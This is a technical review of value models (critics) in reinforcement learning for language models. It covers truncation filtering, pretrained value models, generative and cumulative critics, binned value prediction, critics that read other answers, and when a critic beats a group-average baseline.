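Training programs cut off an answer when it reaches a maximum length. The reward for a truncated answer reflects this limit as much as the quality of the reasoning, so many programs exclude truncated answers from the policy's updates. *EasyPPO* shows that also excluding them from the critic's training changes what the policy learns to maximize.

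Let $C$ be the event that an answer is complete. A critic trained only on complete answers learns $V_C = \mathbb{E}[R \mid C]$ for a prompt, instead of $\mathbb{E}[R]$. To see the consequence, treat the whole answer $y$ as one action and write the average reward of complete answers as a fraction:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \frac{\sum_{y \in C} \pi_\theta(y)\, R(y)}{P(C)}$$

Differentiating with the quotient rule gives

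$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] = \mathbb{E}\left[(R - V_C)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y) \mid C\right]$$

The right side equals the policy's average update when both networks ignore truncated answers. Training then maximizes the average reward of complete answers, regardless of how many answers are complete. Suppose truncated answers earn nothing. A policy that completes 90% of its answers and gets half of those right succeeds 45% of the time. A policy that completes 20% and gets 90% of those right succeeds 18% of the time, but it scores higher on this objective.

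If the critic trains on all answers and only the policy ignores the truncated ones, the baseline is the overall average $V = \mathbb{E}[R]$, and the update gains a second term:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R \mid C] + (V_C - V)\,\nabla_\theta \log P(C)$$

This term encourages complete answers whenever they earn more than the average. Its factor is 0.05 for the first policy in the example and 0.72 for the second, so the incentive to finish grows as more answers are truncated. The derivation holds for whole answers but may not hold exactly for token-level advantages.

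Experiments with Qwen3.5-9B on 200 open-ended coding problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens, support this. When both the policy's and the critic's updates left out truncated answers, the reward of complete answers rose, but nearly all answers eventually hit the limit. With no filtering, the reward collapsed repeatedly. Filtering only the policy's updates worked best, though truncation still spiked near step 160, and a separate mathematics run with the same filtering later collapsed.

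### Prompts with noisy returns

*EasyPPO* attributes much of the remaining instability to differences in noise between prompts. For a value head that computes $\hat V(s) = w \cdot h(s)$ from a hidden state $h(s)$, the gradient of the squared error on one return is $(\hat V(s) - R)\,h(s)$, up to a constant. Its expected squared size is

$$\lVert h(s)\rVert^2 \left[\left(\hat V(s) - \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]\right)^2 + \text{Var}(R \mid s)\right]$$

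As the critic improves, the first term in the brackets shrinks and the second remains. Even with exact predictions, the squared gradient for a prompt solved half the time would be about 25 times as large as for one solved 99% of the time, if their hidden states were similar in size. These gradients cancel over enough answers, but the noisiest prompts can dominate the gradient of any one batch. The differences can be even larger on tasks with graded scores, because some prompts allow a much wider range of scores than others.

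The proposed fix divides each prompt's critic loss by the standard deviation of its returns, with a minimum to avoid dividing by zero. This leaves the best prediction for every state unchanged and affects only how quickly the critic learns from each prompt, whereas dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO changes the policy's objective. In the mathematics runs, a prompt whose 16 answers all had the same result got four times the weight of one with eight right and eight wrong answers. Estimating the standard deviation required 16 or 32 answers per prompt, so with this method the critic can no longer learn from a single answer per prompt.

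The complete method also splits each batch into four parts and updates the critic on each part separately. Gradient clipping shrinks an unusually large update as a whole, so one extreme answer also reduces the effect of the other answers in that update. With smaller parts, fewer answers are affected. The table shows each method's best validation score on FrontierCS (coding problems with graded scores), AIME 2024 and Search-R1 (questions that require several searches).

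| Method | FrontierCS | AIME 2024 | Search-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.90 | 64.06 | 39.48 |
| PPO, filtering only the policy's updates | 13.91 | 60.73 | 41.74 |
| VAPO, without imitation of correct answers | 5.58 | 54.90 | 40.36 |
| EasyPPO | 14.82 | 65.52 | 43.22 |

EasyPPO's relative gains over PPO are 14.89%, 2.28% and 9.47%. These figures come from one run per method and task, and the 1.46-point gain on AIME 2024 is worth less than half of one of its 30 problems. Best scores also don't show whether a run later collapsed, and EasyPPO did best on stability. On Search-R1, PPO and VAPO eventually fell to nearly zero, while EasyPPO kept its gains. In three runs per method on FrontierCS, none of the EasyPPO runs collapsed, but two with policy-only filtering did. VAPO's poor results show that a recipe that works for one model and task may not transfer to others.

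Explained variance rose steadily with EasyPPO on FrontierCS and swung sharply with the other methods. This is weak evidence that EasyPPO's values are accurate. Another critic in the same comparison reached an explained variance near 1 only after its policy had collapsed, perhaps because the outcomes of a failed policy are easy to predict. The results don't include a comparison with repeated continuations, so they support only a claim about stability and final scores.

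### A value model trained beforehand

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, do not train a critic during reinforcement learning. Their argument concerns RLHF, where the reward model learns from human preferences collected beforehand and the critic then learns from the reward model. Because this process adds no new human judgments, they consider it "informationally equivalent" to training a value model directly on the same preferences.

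Huang and colleagues support the claim with a proof that the two approaches lead to nearly the same policy updates. The proof assumes that both value estimates are close to the current policy's true values, but this assumption is what is in doubt. Preference data contain all the available information about which finished answers people like, but an ordinary critic also learns from the policy's own answers how well that policy tends to continue a given prefix. Huang and colleagues try to supply this information by giving the value model a sample of the policy's answers to other questions.

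Huang and colleagues' method, decoupled value policy optimization (DVPO), trains its value model on answers that several language models wrote to the same prompts. Each training target is bootstrapped from the model's own prediction one token ahead. The model is then frozen, and its predictions replace the advantages in PPO's objective. Without a reward model or a critic to train, DVPO used 34% less memory per processor than PPO for a 3-billion-parameter policy and 23% less for an 8-billion-parameter one. Each step took 43% less time for the smaller policy and 32% less for the larger one.

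When training started from the Llama 3 8B base model, DVPO scored almost the same as PPO on three benchmarks of general assistance. DVPO had a clearer lead when training started from the instruction-tuned version. For example, it scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, while PPO scored 36.3.

Huang and colleagues also compared the frozen model with PPO's critic on pairs of finished answers, checking how often each gave the better answer a higher average value. With Llama 3 8B, the frozen model was right 68.1% of the time and the critic 60.6%. With Mistral 7B, the figures were 64.5% and 57.6%. The frozen model kept a similar lead on a second set of prompts. However, ranking finished answers is a reward model's task. The test also puts the critic at a disadvantage, because the critic learned to predict returns for its own policy and the test answers came from other models.

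The evidence on unfinished answers is a single example, a question with the false premise that Beijing is an island. The value model gave 0.21 to the word "not" in the correct reply that Beijing is not an island, and −0.62 to the word "is" in a reply that called Beijing an island. But the scores for the next word, "an", were nearly the same, −0.46 in the correct reply and −0.48 in the wrong one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that a frozen value model may give poor guidance when the policy changes a lot, and they suggest updating it periodically with new preference data.

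## Can one forward pass estimate the value of an unfinished answer?

An ordinary critic reads an unfinished answer once and outputs one number. The fixes described so far improve how that critic learns, but some researchers think the single-pass design is at fault. One pass seems to be enough for a rough estimate of the chance of success. Critics are more accurate when they reason in text before giving a score, or when they can read other answers to the same problem, but even these critics are poor at tracking how individual steps affect the chance of success. Nearly all the evidence comes from mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, and from critics of at most 14 billion parameters.

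### An argument from complexity theory

*Bringing Value Models Back* (April 2026) argues that a critic may not be able to do enough computation in one forward pass. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so the number of sequential steps it can perform in a pass doesn't grow with the length of the answer, but some calculations need more of these steps as the input grows.

The argument uses two classes of problems. P contains the problems a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. The hardest problems in P are called P-complete, and any other problem in P can be translated into one of them. A standard example is finding the output of a large circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Each gate's output depends on earlier gates, and nobody knows a general way to find the final output without working through the gates in order.

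TC$^0$ is the class of problems that can be solved by fixed-depth circuits of threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. A circuit for longer inputs may have more gates, but not more layers. Adding a long list of numbers is in TC$^0$ because the work can be done in parallel. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in P lie outside TC$^0$, though nobody has proved it.

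Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a transformer can solve only problems in TC$^0$ if its numerical precision grows at most logarithmically with input length. They attribute this limit to the parallelism that makes transformers practical to train at scale, and expect similar limits for any architecture that is equally parallel. *Transformers in Uniform TC$^0$* (2024) extended the result to precision far higher than is used in practice.

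*Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (Feng and Zhong, 2023) constructs decision problems whose optimal value function is P-complete. If TC$^0$ and P differ, no critic of fixed depth can represent these functions at every input length, however wide its layers are. Generating text removes this limit, because each new token requires another pass that can build on the previous ones. A transformer that may write a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can solve every problem in P.

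### From the worst case to ordinary mathematics

The theorem concerns the value under the best possible policy, while a critic predicts the value under the current one. In mathematics these values are very different, because a perfect solver could notice any mistake, start again and write the right answer. The optimal value of nearly every prefix is therefore 1, which a critic could predict without reading the prefix.

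A simple example repairs the argument. Suppose each prompt describes a circuit and asks for its output, and the policy always answers "1". The value of a prompt is then 1 if the circuit outputs 1, and 0 otherwise, so computing the current policy's value is P-complete too. The example also shows that information can replace computation, because a critic given the correct output with the prompt only has to check whether that output is 1.

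Even so, the theorem shows only that a fixed-depth critic must fail on some inputs once they are long enough. It doesn't establish how often such a critic fails on competition problems with answers of a few thousand tokens, or how large the errors are. A critic with a small average error could be useful even if it were wrong on the hardest inputs.

Long answers may also be easier to evaluate than the theory suggests, because the policy has already written down its intermediate results. A critic can check many short steps in parallel, even if the policy could not have produced them in parallel. The ordinary critic in the TPPO experiments missed the false claim about $\sin^2 x = 0$, but noticing it takes knowledge of the sine function, not a long calculation.

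Feng and Zhong also constructed problems whose optimal value is NP-complete to compute. Researchers generally believe that no polynomial amount of computation can solve such problems, so written reasoning of practical length wouldn't help there either. The theory shows that written reasoning can help, but only experiments can show whether it helps ordinary critics.

### Larger critics with the same error

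*Bringing Value Models Back* tested this by freezing Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy and training ordinary critics of 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to predict its rewards. It tuned the learning rate and training length for each size, and repeated each setup with ten random seeds. The test used 14,190 unfinished answers to 1,024 problems, each answer with a reference value estimated from 16 continuations.

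The average error was almost the same at every size, as the theory would suggest, but it also varied sharply between seeds, which the theory doesn't explain. If one 8-billion-parameter critic is clearly more accurate than another, the architecture can represent the better function, and training didn't reach it in the worse run. At least some of these critics were therefore limited by their training rather than by their expressiveness.

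Critics that reasoned in text had lower error at every size, improved with size and varied less between seeds. This comparison is better evidence for the design than the flat curve alone, because both kinds of critic learned from the outcomes of the same policy.

### A critic that reasons before it scores

The proposed method, generative actor-critic (GenAC), uses a critic that keeps the language model's ordinary output layer. The critic receives the problem, the unfinished solution, the policy's size and the policy's average success rate. It is prompted to judge the difficulty of the problem, infer the policy's ability from the text, look for progress or errors, and then give a whole number from 0 to 10. Dividing that number by 10 gives the value.

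The critic first imitates reasoning written by GPT-5. It then trains by reinforcement learning on the frozen policy's answers, with a reward of

$$1 - (R - \hat V)^2$$

where $R$ is the outcome of the answer. For a state with success probability $p$, the expected reward is

$$1 - p(1-p) - (\hat V - p)^2$$

so the best score is the tenth closest to $p$. After this stage, the critic and the policy train together. The table gives the mean squared error with and without the information about the policy.

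| Critic | With information about the policy | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, no training on this task | 0.129 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, no training | 0.299 | 0.308 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitation | 0.137 | 0.164 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base after imitation and reinforcement learning | 0.051 | 0.058 |

The untrained 8-billion-parameter model did worse than always answering 0.5, which can't give an error above 0.25. GPT-5 did better, but even with the information about the policy, its error was 2.5 times that of the trained critic. GPT-5 can evaluate the mathematics, but it can't determine how often this particular policy repairs its mistakes or makes new ones.

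An ordinary critic trained on the policy's outcomes had an error of 0.067 on the same set of problems, about half of GPT-5's. Training on the policy's own outcomes therefore mattered more than reasoning. Among critics with that training, reasoning reduced the error by a smaller amount, from 0.067 to 0.053 in the direct comparison. It reduced the error more on problems from other sources, by 39% on MATH, 53% on AIME 2024 and 49% on GPQA, a set of science questions. If the prompt gave the policy's average success rate on each new set, some of this reduction would come from that information about the set's difficulty.

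The generative critic was also better at choosing the best of several possible next segments.

| Candidates | Random choice | Ordinary critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0% | 60.4% | 71.1% |
| 4 | 25.0% | 38.8% | 49.2% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20.4% | 33.2% |

The generative critic still failed to pick the best of eight candidates two times out of three. Some of these misses matter little, because 32 continuations can't reliably separate candidates of similar value. The 11-point scale also makes ties likely, so the result may depend on how the test handled ties.

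### Gains in training and their cost

With Qwen3-8B-Base as the policy, GenAC reached an average accuracy of 51.9% on six mathematics benchmarks after 200 rounds. Over three runs each, GRPO averaged 50.0% and VC-PPO, which has an ordinary pretrained critic, averaged 50.9%. The researchers describe GenAC as clearly better than both, but they report only one GenAC run. It beat the best VC-PPO run by 0.7 points, while the three VC-PPO runs differ by up to 0.8 points. The gain comes entirely from two small benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023. On the other four, GenAC is within about half a point of VC-PPO's average.

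GenAC might gain more at a lower $\lambda$, since at the $\lambda = 1$ of these runs its better values could only reduce noise.

The critic writes about 300 tokens for each segment of about 120 tokens. The researchers estimate that a round of GenAC takes 2.1 times as much computation as PPO and 3.8 times as much as GRPO. VinePPO with four continuations per segment would take 4.3 times as much as PPO. Including the critic's initial training, GenAC needs about 4.5 times as much computation as GRPO, which could use the difference to train for longer or on more answers.

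The estimate assumes that the critic processes each token of the policy's answer only once, which requires reusing computation between overlapping prefixes. Without this reuse, the critic would process about 17,000 tokens for a 2,048-token answer. Scoring only five segments per answer would reduce the estimated compute to 1.2 times that of PPO, but the researchers did not test how this would affect accuracy.

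### Adding up evidence in log-odds

TPPO, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, keeps the single pass and changes how the critic builds its prediction. The idea is that each new token is evidence about whether the answer will succeed. For a fixed policy and a right-or-wrong reward, Bayes' rule gives

$$V(s_{t+1}) = \frac{V(s_t)\,P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

$$1 - V(s_{t+1}) = \frac{(1-V(s_t))\,P(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}{P(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

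Dividing the first equation by the second removes the shared denominator. Taking logarithms then gives

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} = \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} + \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}$$

The left side is the log-odds of success. If the value is 0.5 and a token is four times as common in answers that will succeed as in answers that will fail, the odds rise from 1 to 4 and the value to 0.8. Another such token raises the odds to 16 and the value to 0.94.

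The critic therefore outputs a number $f_\phi(s_i)$ at each position, adds the numbers up and converts the sum to a probability:

$$\hat V_t = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z_t}}, \qquad z_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} f_\phi(s_i)$$

It trains on the final outcome with cross-entropy loss, which heavily penalizes confident wrong predictions. Each output affects every later prediction, so it receives an error signal from each one.

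The derivation doesn't guarantee that the outputs match the true evidence. Any sequence of values strictly between 0 and 1 can be written as a sequence of log-odds changes, and an ordinary critic with a bounded output can represent the same values. The new form only changes which predictions are easy to learn. The complexity argument still applies to it, because addition is in TC$^0$.

With the new form, the critic starts with nearly the same prediction for easy and hard problems and moves away from it as the answer grows. Its first output averaged −0.027 with a standard deviation of 0.005, which corresponds to a value close to 0.49 for almost every prompt. The ordinary critic, by contrast, tends to learn each prompt's difficulty and then barely change its prediction.

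### Better scores with little better tracking

Wang and colleagues tested critics on a frozen Qwen3-8B-Base policy. The cumulative critic correctly predicted the direction of measured changes 52.71% of the time (95% confidence interval 51.67% to 53.77%), compared with 50.70% for an ordinary critic with the same cross-entropy loss. Yet when critic and policy trained together, TPPO had higher average accuracy than PPO on seven mathematics benchmarks, with 41.6% against 34.6% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 45.9% against 37.5% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

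Getting two more directions right in every hundred probably did not cause such gains by improving credit for individual steps. These runs used $\lambda = 1$, where the critic is only a baseline and can help by getting the overall level of the values right. On AIME answers, TPPO's predictions were closer to Monte Carlo values than PPO's at every position tested.

During joint training, TPPO's lead over PPO in predicting directions grew to between 3.9 and 6.8 points over the last four of five checkpoints. TPPO's accuracy was only about 52.7% at the final checkpoint, so much of the lead came from PPO's critic falling below 50%.

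Wang and colleagues also report much better agreement between the signs of the critic's advantages and those of advantages computed from Monte Carlo values. But at $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is $R - \hat V$, which is positive after a success and negative after a failure for any prediction between 0 and 1. The reference advantage has the same sign unless all 128 continuations had the same outcome as the original answer. In that case it is zero, which counts as a disagreement. For a critic bounded between 0 and 1, the measure therefore reflects only how often at least one continuation had a different outcome from the original answer. The table compares the reported gains with the difference in how often the measured value changed between neighbouring points.

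| Policy updates | TPPO's gain in advantage sign accuracy | TPPO's excess share of nonzero value changes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.8 points | 1.9 points |
| 200 | 15.3 points | 13.8 points |
| 300 | 16.6 points | 14.8 points |
| 400 | 19.9 points | 19.8 points |
| 500 | 19.4 points | 19.0 points |

The close match suggests that the gain comes mostly from TPPO's policy leaving more answers undecided. PPO's unbounded critic may also have reduced agreement somewhat by predicting values below 0 or above 1.

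This suggests that steadier training is a likely source of the benchmark gains. TPPO's policy updates were smaller, and its policy stayed varied for longer. An ordinary critic with cross-entropy and a bounded output also beat plain PPO, though by less than TPPO did. The cumulative critic with squared error deteriorated early, so the sum doesn't help without a suitable loss. TPPO also beat PPO at $\lambda = 0.95$ and with one-step advantages over whole segments. Predicted changes do affect the average update in those settings, but whether better tracking was the reason for the gains can't be determined from final scores alone.

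### Predicting a distribution over bins

Another redesign replaces the critic's single number with a set of probabilities. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Start Classifying*, divide the range from −0.1 to 1.1 into 101 bins. The critic gives each bin $i$ a probability $p_i$, and the value is the average of the bin centres $z_i$:

$$\hat V = \sum_{i=1}^{101} p_i\, z_i$$

For a correct answer, the training target puts about half its probability in the bin that contains 1 and most of the rest in the two neighbouring bins. This smoothing is called HL-Gauss. The critic trains with a cross-entropy loss, and PPO uses only the mean of the critic's predicted distribution.

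With a right-or-wrong reward and $\lambda = 1$, every target is centred on 0 or 1. At a state with a 70% chance of success, an exact critic would put 70% of its probability near 1 and 30% near 0. The middle bins add no information, since the chance of success already determines the whole distribution. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that squared error is statistically valid here. They attribute the benefit to easier optimization and better calibration (closer agreement between predicted and actual success rates).

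The table compares results for several targets using Qwen2.5-Math-7B. It gives average accuracy on five competition sets and the percentage of problems for which at least one of 256 answers was correct.

| Critic | Average accuracy | At least one of 256 correct |
|---|---|---|
| One number, squared error | 15.9% | 38.5% |
| Two classes, success or failure | 15.5% | 45.7% |
| 101 bins, all probability in the nearest bin | 14.9% | 43.6% |
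| 101 bins, probability split between two bins | 17.6% | 45.0% |
| 101 bins, HL-Gauss | 18.7% | 48.1% |

Using more outputs is not enough, because putting all the probability in one bin, with no smoothing, gave the lowest average accuracy, 14.9%. The effect of smoothing is also irregular. HL-Gauss scored 18.7% with its default width, but 17.0% and 16.5% with wider smoothing. These targets all represent the same two outcomes, so part of the difference may be variation between training runs. Only repeated runs could separate this from a real effect of the target. HL-Gauss also beat ordinary PPO by 1.9 points with Qwen3-4B-Base and by 2.2 points on question answering with a search engine, so chance is less likely to explain the whole gain.

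Calibration provides more direct evidence. On 7,680 unfinished AIME answers with 256 continuations each, HL-Gauss reduced the critic's Brier score, a squared-error measure of probability predictions, by 19%. The largest improvement was on unfinished answers where success was possible but unlikely, which the ordinary critic tended to overrate.

Zhou and colleagues also consider it an advantage that HL-Gauss gave successes and failures advantages of nearly equal size, +0.458 and −0.466. The ordinary critic gave +0.227 and −0.597. But equal size isn't a sign of accuracy in general. If a fraction $q$ of answers succeeds, exact values make the average advantage zero, which requires

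$$\frac{\text{average size after failure}}{\text{average size after success}} = \frac{q}{1-q}$$

This ratio is 1 only when half the answers succeed, so the comparison with Monte Carlo values is better evidence that HL-Gauss improved the critic.

### A critic that reads other answers

*Privy to the Foil* (Liang, Tang and colleagues, September 2026) adds to the critic's input and leaves its output unchanged. Its method, πPPO, samples eight answers to each prompt. When the critic evaluates one of them, it also receives one correct and one incorrect answer from the other seven, each labelled with its result. If the other seven were all correct, it receives two correct answers. If they were all wrong, it receives two wrong answers and the reference answer. The policy receives none of these examples. Because the choice of examples depends on the results of the other seven answers, it also gives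 the critic some information about how hard the problem is.

This extra material must not include the answer being evaluated, because the critic could then use its label to predict the exact reward at every position. At $\lambda = 1$, every advantage would be $R - R = 0$, and the policy would learn nothing. A partial leak could still bias the update. The other answers are safe to use, as in RLOO's baseline, because the policy sampled them independently.

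Liang and colleagues describe value estimation as an information problem. They prove that extra material can't raise the lowest achievable prediction error, and suggest that it can reduce the uncertainty left by the prefix. But for a fixed policy, the other answers don't change how the policy will finish this one. If $I$ is the extra material, then

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, I] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t] = V(s_t)$$

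An exact critic would gain nothing from the extra material, but a real critic benefits because the other answers contain information it would otherwise have to compute or recall, such as the correct result, a method that works and a typical mistake. They also show how the current policy behaves, which helps when the policy is changing. The extra material replaces some of the critic's computation, much as the correct output did in the circuit example.

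Critics that could read other answers estimated value much more accurately. With a critic the same size as the policy, explained variance rose from 0.446 to 0.692 for Qwen3-4B and from 0.564 to 0.659 for Qwen3-8B. Average accuracy on five competition sets rose from 43.5% to 50.3% for the 4B model and from 47.9% to 51.6% for the 8B model. Even a 0.6-billion-parameter critic that could read other answers reached an explained variance of 0.655, compared with 0.446 for the ordinary 4-billion-parameter critic.

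Liang and colleagues also compared the 8-billion-parameter critics' estimates with averages over 256 continuations. At the last position tested, the mean squared error was about 0.05 for πPPO and 0.15 for PPO. The improvement was smaller for predicting changes in value within an answer. In the two kinds of reasoning that made up about 90% of the steps, the correlation between predicted and measured changes was near zero for PPO and about 0.2 for πPPO, which accounts for only 4% of the variation.

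Giving the πPPO critic only the reference answer raised the policy's accuracy to just 45.6% and 48.5%, so whole answers seem to be more useful. This suggests that most of the gain doesn't come from comparing a finished result with the correct one, though it could for BPCO's critic, which sees the reference answer. Removing the labels, or showing two answers with the same result where possible, also lost most of the gain. Only the policy's scores are reported for these ablations, so it's unclear which kind of material made the values more accurate.

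### Computation, output or information?

The strongest evidence that one forward pass does too little computation is that GenAC's critics improved with size while ordinary critics did not. But reasoning is not the only difference between the two kinds of critic. GenAC's critics also keep the pretrained output layer, choose among eleven scores, train by reinforcement learning and receive a description of the policy. Testing a generative critic that scores without reasoning would show how much the reasoning contributes. The πPPO results also show that, with the right input, a small one-pass critic can predict much better than a larger one.

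TPPO and HL-Gauss show that changing the critic's output can help without adding computation or information. These changes seem to make the critic better calibrated and training steadier. There is much less evidence that they help the critic identify good steps. With a frozen policy, replacing squared error with cross-entropy barely changed how accurately the ordinary critic predicted the direction of changes in value.

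The best-supported explanation for errors in the overall level of the values is that the critic lacks information. A trained critic has information about the policy that GPT-5 lacks, and giving a critic other answers to the same problem produces the largest reported rise in explained variance. But information and computation are hard to separate, because a written solution contains the results of thousands of passes through the policy. Researchers could test their effects by training critics on one frozen policy, with and without reasoning and with and without other answers. Comparing the critics' predicted changes in value with the same Monte Carlo values would show whether either addition helps a critic identify a good step or only a promising answer.

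## When does a learned critic beat a group average?

A learned critic is the better baseline when the chance of success changes a lot during a task and the critic can predict those changes. Long tasks with tools or an environment are more likely to meet both conditions than short written answers. For short answers, the average reward of a group works about as well and needs no training. A critic also has an advantage when rollouts take a lot of time or compute, or when each prompt gets only one answer. The experiments mostly fit this pattern, but few researchers repeated their training runs, and the methods they compared usually differ in more than the baseline.

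### The variance condition

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, treat the choice as a comparison of variances. With $\lambda = 1$ the advantage is the return minus the baseline, so the better baseline is the one that leaves less variance. The return from a state differs from the state's true value only by the luck $\varepsilon$ of what comes afterwards:

$$G = V(s) + \varepsilon$$

Let $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ be the variance of that luck, $\sigma_V^2$ the variance of true values across states, and $\sigma_\delta^2$ the variance of the critic's error $\delta = \hat V - V$. Subtracting the critic's prediction leaves

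$$\text{Var}(G - \hat V) = \text{Var}(\varepsilon - \delta) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\delta^2$$

and subtracting a constant average $c$ leaves

$$\text{Var}(G - c) = \sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_V^2$$

The critic therefore wins when its error variance is below the variance of the true values. Putting both results into the definition of explained variance gives

$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_\delta^2}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + \sigma_V^2} = \frac{\sigma_V^2 - \sigma_\delta^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2}$$

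which is positive under the same condition. Suppose the true values have a variance of 0.04 and the return noise is 0.15.

| Baseline | Variance of the advantage | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| Constant average | 0.15 + 0.04 = 0.19 | 0 |
| Critic with error variance 0.02 | 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Critic with error variance 0.06 | 0.15 + 0.06 = 0.21 | −0.11 |

The last critic may contain real information about the states and still do worse than the average. Value flattening alone makes a critic less useful than it could be, but it can't make the critic a worse baseline than a constant. For example, if a critic predicts only half of every difference between states, its error variance is a quarter of $\sigma_V^2$, or 0.01 here, and the advantage has a variance of 0.16.

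The derivation assumes a single reward at the end of the answer and $\lambda = 1$. With a lower $\lambda$, the critic's errors also bias the updates, and explained variance doesn't measure that bias. The derivation also assumes that the critic's errors are unrelated to the randomness in the rest of the answer, which holds if the critic hasn't yet trained on the same answers.

The derivation treats the group average as an exact constant, but a real group average is noisy. Subtracting the average of seven other answers leaves a variance of 0.19 × 8/7 = 0.217, slightly more than the 0.21 left by the worse critic. With small groups, a critic with slightly negative explained variance can therefore beat the group average.

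Pan and colleagues' method, EVPO (explained variance policy optimization), applies the condition during training by computing explained variance on each batch. It subtracts the critic's predictions if explained variance is positive and the average otherwise. A weighted mix of the two could do better than either, but the best weight depends on the true values, which are unknown.

Pan and colleagues prove that the switch never leaves more variance than the better of the two baselines. The proof uses the exact explained variance, which in practice has to be estimated from a batch. Assuming roughly normal distributions, the estimate for the better critic in the table has the right sign about 60% of the time with eight answers and about 87% with 128. The switch also depends on the rewards of the answers it is applied to, so the baseline is no longer fully independent of the tokens, which adds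 a small bias.

### The position at which the method reads the value

All answers to one prompt start from the same state, so the critic outputs the same number for each of them there, and subtracting it doesn't change the variance of the returns. Explained variance within the group is therefore exactly zero at that state, however good the critic is, and EVPO's rule would choose the group average. By the last token, the outcome is nearly determined, and the true values vary about as much as the rewards. A critic that only recognizes a correct final result would have high explained variance there, even if its earlier predictions were poor.

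The position therefore largely determines the result, but *EVPO* does not specify which position it uses. The algorithm computes a value for every token, then calculates explained variance from one value per answer, written without a token index. The resulting decision applies to the whole answer. Calculating explained variance separately for each tenth of the answer, for example, would show where the critic helps without further passes through the network.

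The comparison also depends on which answers go into the calculation. The formula in *EVPO* uses answers to a single prompt, but the measurements on one of the test games combine all 128 rollouts of an update. When prompts are combined, a critic gets credit for knowing which prompts are hard, which a group average also captures. In the earlier two-prompt example, the average of seven other answers to the same prompt has an explained variance of 0.59 across both prompts. A critic with an explained variance of 0.3 would beat a single average for the whole batch but lose clearly to the group average.

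### Games, shopping and mathematics

Pan and colleagues compared the methods on four tasks. In Sokoban, the model must push a box onto a target in a six-by-six grid. In FrozenLake, it must cross a four-by-four grid where only a third of its moves go in the intended direction. In WebShop, it must find and buy a product that matches a description. The fourth task is competition mathematics. The model had 7 billion parameters for mathematics and 3 billion for the other tasks. The table gives the best validation success rate of each method. StarPO-S is a version of PPO that filters out rollouts with little variation in reward.

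| Method | Sokoban | FrozenLake | WebShop | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.5% | 33.2% |
| PPO | 31.4% | 61.1% | 25.2% | 37.3% |
| StarPO-S | 45.5% | 35.9% | 17.8% | 37.1% |
| GRPO | 15.6% | 23.4% | 14.3% | 37.9% |
| DAPO | 16.2% | 20.7% | 12.7% | 38.5% |
| EVPO | 60.4% | 68.4% | 30.3% | 41.6% |

PPO beat GRPO by 11 to 38 points on the first three tasks. GRPO was ahead by 0.6 points on mathematics, a difference of three answers out of 512 on the test.

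The variance condition suggests why. In the two grid games, the state lists the coordinates of the player and the other objects after every turn. One push into a corner can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable, so true values differ widely between states, and the critic can detect these differences from the coordinates. In FrozenLake, the critic can also account for an earlier slip when it evaluates later moves. In mathematics, the critic has only the policy's own text to work from, so its errors are probably larger relative to the differences in value.

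However, the experimental setup favoured PPO and EVPO. Pan and colleagues chose the learning rates for each task by how much PPO improved on the untrained model, using one seed, and generally used the same rates for the other methods. On Sokoban, PPO and EVPO trained for 500 updates and the others for 400. GRPO finished there less than two points above the untrained model, so its run may have failed because the learning rate was chosen to suit PPO.

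Each score is also the highest that the run reached on only 32 validation tasks, with 16 attempts at each. Taking the best of many noisy measurements inflates the result. EVPO's lead over DAPO on mathematics is 16 of 512 answers. When EVPO switches to the group average, it also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, so EVPO and GRPO differ in more than the switch.

To test whether a noisy critic causes harm, Pan and colleagues took a FrozenLake policy that had finished training with PPO and trained it for 150 more updates, adding random noise to every critic prediction. The predictions averaged about 0.5 in size, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.3, 1, 3 or 10. Success fell further with each increase and collapsed at 10. The experiment shows that critic noise harms the policy, but not that the boundary is at zero explained variance. Returns between 0 and 1 have a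 variance of at most 0.25, so the three larger noise levels all lower explained variance to −3 or below, far past zero.

A more relevant test compared switching thresholds from −0.2 to 0.2, and zero worked best. Chance differences between runs could explain part of that pattern.

On Sokoban, the critic's explained variance stayed near or below zero for about the first 150 of PPO's 500 updates. Learning was faster when the group average replaced the critic for the first 50 updates, or when the critic trained alone for 200 updates beforehand. A short training run may therefore end before the critic becomes useful, which is another reason to prefer the average for simple tasks.

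### The effect of task length

Suppose a task has ten stages, the policy passes each one with probability 0.93, and a single failure ruins the task. The policy then succeeds 48% of the time, so the average of a large group gives a baseline of about 0.48 at every stage. But a policy that reaches the last stage without a failure has a 93% chance of success. At that stage, the mean squared advantage is 0.264 with the group average as the baseline and 0.065 with the exact value.

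The group average also penalizes every action after a failure, as it does in mathematics. With only one stage, the two baselines are identical. A critic's benefit therefore grows with the number of points where the outcome can change, rather than with the number of tokens alone.

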